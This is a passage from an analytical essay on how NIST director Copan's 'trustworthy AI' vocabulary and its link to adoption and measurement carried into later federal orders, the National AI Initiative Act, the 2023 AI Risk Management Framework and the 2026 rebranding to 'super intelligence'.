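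He also explained more concretely than before how standards can make money for a country. A standard-essential patent covers technology that a product must use to comply with a standard, so every manufacturer of a compliant phone needs a license, and the patent's owner can collect royalties. Copan said that world trade in intellectual property reached $1.1 trillion in 2023, with a U.S. surplus of more than $130 billion, and that such licenses drove much of this trade. Licensing works well for telecommunications, but a standard for testing whether an AI system is reliable may not require anyone's patented technology. It would help American companies mainly by influencing what buyers ask for.

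His account of the race with China was mixed. He cited a tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that put China ahead in 57 of 64 technologies, and he said China far outpaced the United States in international patents in several fields, including AI. But he also cited an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, where he is a senior adviser, that gave the United States the advantage in a group of technologies that includes AI. Which country leads depends on whether one counts only research and patents or also capital, research networks and the companies that bring technologies together.

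In 2019, Copan called American influence over 5G standards a top priority. That year the government restricted dealings with Chinese organizations on the Commerce Department's "entity list", which affected American participation in standards work. In 2026 he called the result "a self-inflicted wound" that had damaged the position of American companies. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so he was criticizing a policy of the department he had served in. That year he also told senators that canceled grants and staff losses since 2025 had slowed progress in quantum technology, biotechnology and energy, although as director he had defended a budget that would have cut 400 jobs.

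Copan mentioned AI only briefly, writing that international partnerships help the United States find "the balance between voluntary consensus standards and regulations" for AI and other new technologies. In 2019 he had praised a framework for not being regulatory, but here he accepted that regulation has a place. He did not say what it should require.

Accounts of the hearing include no further remarks by Copan on AI. Research funding was the central issue, according to Legis1, a congressional news service. Li (2026) reported in *Crawfish soup on Mars?* that Republicans stressed China's rising research spending and Democrats warned about Trump's cuts. Senator Ted Budd, the chairman, praised a paper on technology transfer that Copan had written at NIST. He also wanted Congress to judge American competitiveness partly by influence over international standards and by "technology adoption and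 diffusion", according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Chairs Subcommittee Hearing to Examine U.S. Competition with China* (2026). Budd did not mention trust, although standards and adoption had both been part of Copan's case for trustworthy AI.

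## How later federal AI policy used the same vocabulary

Three ideas from Copan's argument also appear in later federal documents: trustworthiness consists of separate properties, measurement can show whether a system has them, and people adopt AI when they trust it. President Trump and Congress used these ideas in the last weeks of Copan's term, and NIST then built its AI Risk Management Framework around them. In late 2026 NIST still measures AI systems and connects trust with adoption, but its summary of that work lists fewer properties than Copan did.

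### Rules for the government's own AI

On December 3, 2020, Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (White House, 2020), which covers the AI that federal agencies use. He wrote that the "adoption and acceptance of AI will depend significantly on public trust". Copan had called trust "essential for adoption". Trump's claim is weaker than Copan's, and it fits government AI less well than commercial products, because customers who distrust a company's software can often go elsewhere. But people applying for disability benefits have to deal with the agency whatever software it uses, so the agency can adopt a system they distrust.

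The order contains nine principles. AI must be accurate, reliable and effective, as well as safe, secure and resilient, and experts and users must be able to understand it well enough. Agencies must use it lawfully and where the benefits significantly outweigh the risks, and they must document, monitor, disclose and be accountable for that use. Copan's list also includes accuracy, reliability and privacy, which the order treats as part of acting lawfully. His terms "explainability" and "robustness" are similar to the order's "understandable" and "resilient". But much of the order concerns the conduct of officials, and software tests can't show whether an agency has trained its staff or made clear who is responsible for a decision.

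Agencies also had to ensure that their AI applications were "regularly tested against these Principles". Trump did not say which tests to use or what result would be good enough, and gave NIST no part in choosing the tests. He told agencies to keep using voluntary consensus standards where they existed, but NIST had found in 2019 that none were available yet for trustworthiness.

Unlike NIST's advice to companies, the order was binding on the agencies it covered. Each had to publish an inventory of its AI uses, update it every year, and fix or retire any use that did not comply. But the exceptions were wide and included defense and national security systems, research, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors.

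### Congress orders a framework

The National AI Initiative Act became law on January 1, 2021, as part of the annual defense act. Its section on NIST, now *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2021) in the U.S. Code, gave the agency's director two years to develop a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI. In 2020, under Copan, NIST had told Senator Roy Blunt that such a framework "may be premature".

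Congress required the framework to establish common definitions for "aspects of trustworthiness" and named twelve: explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification and interpretability. The list mixes properties of a system, such as safety, with faults, such as bias, and activities, such as validation. It omits reliability, the only property on all four lists that NIST and House staff produced in 2019 and 2020. NIST still had to define the terms and work out how they related to one another.

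Under the law, the director "shall" develop the framework but "may" support measurement research, including benchmarks for accuracy, transparency and safety, so the measurement work is optional. Congress authorized $64 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2021, rising to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025, but it has to provide the money separately. The administration had asked for $24 million for fiscal 2020.

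The NIST section does not mention trust as a condition of adoption. Congress could want trustworthy AI for other reasons, such as preventing harm, so the law does not depend on Copan's claim about markets.

### What the framework changed

NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It hoped to "cultivate trust in AI technologies and promote AI innovation while mitigating risk", according to the press release in Dark Reading's *NIST Risk Management Framework Aims to Improve Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The framework groups the characteristics of trustworthy AI under seven headings, which NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) sets out. All five of Copan's properties are there, but several now share a heading with something else:

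| Property | NIST's standards plan, August 2019 | Copan's testimony, January 2020 | Risk Management Framework, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Yes | Under "valid and reliable" |
| Reliability | Yes | Yes | "Valid and reliable" |
| Robustness | Not on the main list | Yes | Under "valid and reliable" |
| Explainability | Yes | Yes | "Explainable and interpretable" |
| Privacy | In a separate table | Yes | "Privacy-enhanced" |
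| Safety | Yes | No | "Safe" |
| Security and resilience | Yes | No | "Secure and resilient" |
| Fairness | "Objectivity" is closest | No | "Fair with harmful bias managed" |
| Accountability | In a text box only | No | "Accountable and transparent" |
| Transparency | No | No | "Accountable and transparent" |

The framework restored safety, which had been in the 2019 plan. NIST now drew on an international standard to define a safe system as one that, under defined conditions, does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. It advised organizations to deal most urgently with risks of serious injury or death, and to keep the ability to shut a system down. The definition covers people who never bought or chose the system, whom Copan had largely left out of his argument about markets.

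NIST was slower to add fairness and accountability to its main list. It proposed eight characteristics of trustworthy AI in 2021, and that October it tried to clarify how characteristics differ from principles in a draft, *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021). By March 2022 it counted reducing harmful bias among the characteristics but called fairness, transparency and accountability "principles", according to a NIST release (2022). Ten months later, NIST listed all three as characteristics.

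That change made trustworthiness harder to measure. NIST acknowledged that ideas of fairness differ between cultures and applications, and that a system with little harmful bias can still be unfair. For example, its predictions might be balanced across demographic groups while people with some disabilities cannot use it. Accountability depends on how an organization behaves as well as on its software. NIST's diagram of the characteristics shows accountability and transparency as a box alongside all the others, with validity and reliability as the base.

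The framework also made progress on the definitions NIST had lacked in 2020. It borrowed several from international standards, including one that defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A laboratory can test for this once someone specifies the requirements, time and conditions.

But NIST was more cautious about measurement than Copan had been when he spoke of using it to "assure" trustworthiness. It wrote that people should use their judgment to choose the metrics and thresholds, and that dealing with the characteristics one at a time "will not ensure AI system trustworthiness". Improving one can weaken another. For instance, a hospital with few patient records might alter the data to protect patients' privacy and get a less accurate diagnostic system. Measurement can show how much accuracy the hospital would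 lose, but NIST said such an analysis does not show which choice to make, because that depends on the values at stake.

### Where the vocabulary came from

Later officials may have taken these words from Copan, NIST's staff may have carried them from one document to the next, or everyone may have drawn on older sources. All three explanations could be partly true, but each would leave different evidence in the documents.

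The lists of properties suggest that the vocabulary came mainly from NIST's staff. NIST's draft standards plan of July 2, 2019, *A Plan for Federal Engagement in AI Standards*, listed accuracy, reliability, robustness, security, explainability, safety and privacy. All five properties that Copan named in his testimony six months later, in January 2020, are on that list. The final plan replaced robustness with resiliency and moved privacy elsewhere, so Copan's list is closer to the draft than to the published version.

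The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 lists the same seven properties in alphabetical order (U.S. Code, *National Institute of Standards and Technology for the Future*, 2022). Copan's testimony omits safety and security, but NIST's release of March 2022 contains all seven, so Congress could have found them in the agency's more recent work.

Elham Tabassi worked on both documents. NIST credits the 2019 plan to Tabassi, Lisa Carnahan, Michael Hogan and Matthew Heyman, and its citation for the framework, Tabassi (2023), *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, names only Tabassi as author. Copan had left NIST two years before the framework came out. An official citation does not show who wrote each sentence, however, and a director can influence a document without being its author.

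Tabassi testified to Congress for NIST again in 2023, with wording close to her testimony of the previous year. She said identifying and reducing risks were "essential steps towards the development of trustworthy AI systems". Copan had used "essential" to describe the link between trust and adoption, but Tabassi's claim would hold even if people readily adopted AI they distrusted.

Congress sometimes copied NIST's documents more directly. The 2019 plan called for "a clear career development and promotion path" for federal staff who work on AI standards. According to NIST's reply, a congressional committee later used the same words when it told the Department of Commerce to create one. The copied phrase concerns staffing, however, rather than trust.

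Executive Order 13859 used the word "trustworthy" before Copan testified on AI. An expert group appointed by the European Commission released draft ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in December 2018 and the final version on April 8, 2019, the day before Copan spoke of trustworthiness at the House budget hearing. The final version listed seven requirements, including robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability.

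In May 2019 the United States joined other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in adopting AI principles that cover many of the same topics. NIST cited these principles in its standards plan that August and wrote that "standards flow from principles". It also wanted standards to help AI systems work "in a robust, secure and safe way throughout their life cycles", wording very close to the OECD's.

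In December 2022 American and European officials agreed to develop compatible definitions of "trustworthy" and other terms, building on work by the OECD and two international standards bodies, according to NIST's *Joint TTC Roadmap* (2022). NIST also drafted a table, the *Crosswalk*, that matches the framework's characteristics with the OECD principles, the proposed EU AI Act and Executive Order 13960. The table shows that the texts are similar, but not that one was derived from another. However, the international texts NIST was comparing with its own did include fairness and accountability, which Copan had left out.

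The vocabulary was in wide use by the Senate hearing of January 15, 2020. Before any witness spoke, Senator Roger Wicker, the chairman, called for global standards to make AI "reliable, safe, fair, and accurate", according to the hearing record. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the White House, testified just before Copan and praised the OECD principles for supporting "the trustworthy development of AI".

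Kratsios said in his written testimony that the United States was working with the G7 countries "to support increasing trust in and adoption of AI". Copan had drawn a similar link between trust and the market. Kratsios also described draft White House guidance, published two days earlier, that would have regulators consider fairness, transparency, safety and security. None of those four words is on Copan's list of properties. The two men served in the same administration and may have read each other's drafts, so the testimony does not establish who borrowed from whom. They could also have taken the link from Executive Order 13859, which mentions public trust and adoption.

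Copan may have had some influence on this vocabulary. He led NIST while it wrote the standards plan, and he presented its AI work to both chambers of Congress. The NIST provisions of the 2020 act built on several bills from the 2019–2020 Congress, according to Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021). Legislators therefore had time to hear him before they settled the text. Neither those provisions nor Executive Order 13960 names him, but this is only weak evidence against his influence because laws and orders rarely credit agency heads. Stronger evidence against it is that most of the words appeared in NIST drafts, presidential orders or international texts before he used them in testimony.

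### From "safety" to "super intelligence"

President Joe Biden put safety first in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). He began with AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril", then described its benefits and the damage that irresponsible use could do. Copan's 2020 passages on AI also mentioned risks, but began with confidence, research and an expanded market.

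Trump revoked Biden's order after returning to office in January 2025. That December, he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "onerous regulations" that hinder American leadership, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Copan also wanted American leadership, but he had presented a lack of confidence in AI as something to overcome, whereas the White House blames regulation in its summary of the plan.

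The meaning of "bias" was also shifting. In the same month Trump signed an order to stop the federal government from using AI models with what the White House called "ideological biases or social agendas". NIST's face recognition researchers had used the term to mean differences in error rates between groups of people. A model could pass a test for one kind of bias and fail a test for the other, so an agency that promises unbiased AI now has to say which kind it means.

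In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, according to NIST (2025). The center stayed within NIST and became the main government contact for companies that want to test AI systems. It has since changed its name again, and its NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

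CAISSI no longer has "safety" in its name, but it continues some of the center's safety work. It evaluates AI capabilities that could threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It also looks for hidden access points in foreign systems. Its mission statement does not use the word "trustworthy". It is also tasked with helping ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards" (SI stands for super intelligence). In 2019 Copan had complained that other countries wanted to lead standards committees in order to dominate them.

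Measurement remains central to the center's work. In late 2026, NIST was seeking comments, due by February 22, 2027, on draft practices for evaluating "uplift", which usually means how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. A large uplift is welcome when the task is fixing software but alarming when it is making a chemical weapon, so a high score, though useful to know in both cases, no longer means that the system deserves more trust.

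The new name comes from Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the change applies to agencies' websites, reports and other official communications, but existing laws keep the old term. The order also keeps the 2020 act's definition of AI for now. NIST therefore still has a legal duty to develop and update a framework for trustworthy AI.

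That could change, because the order requires Kratsios, now Trump's assistant for science and technology, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence. Wiley warned that federal terms might also diverge from those in international standards. This would affect NIST more than most agencies, since its 2019 plan included shared terms among the areas standards should cover.

NIST changed its main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after Trump signed the order. The page dates from June 2017, four months before Copan became director, but its wording is now very different. By late November 2026, NIST was saying that with a better understanding of how the technology works, "companies can trust, adopt and export American SI". This is close to Copan's argument, with exports in place of leadership, but narrower because it refers to trust by companies and not by the public.

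NIST now says it measures performance, reliability and security. Of these, only reliability comes directly from Copan's five properties, though performance can include accuracy. The page's summary omits privacy, explainability, fairness and accountability, although NIST still promises tools for "trustworthy and responsible super intelligence technologies". The longer list remains in the 2023 framework, which NIST is revising, and in the 2020 act, which only Congress can change.
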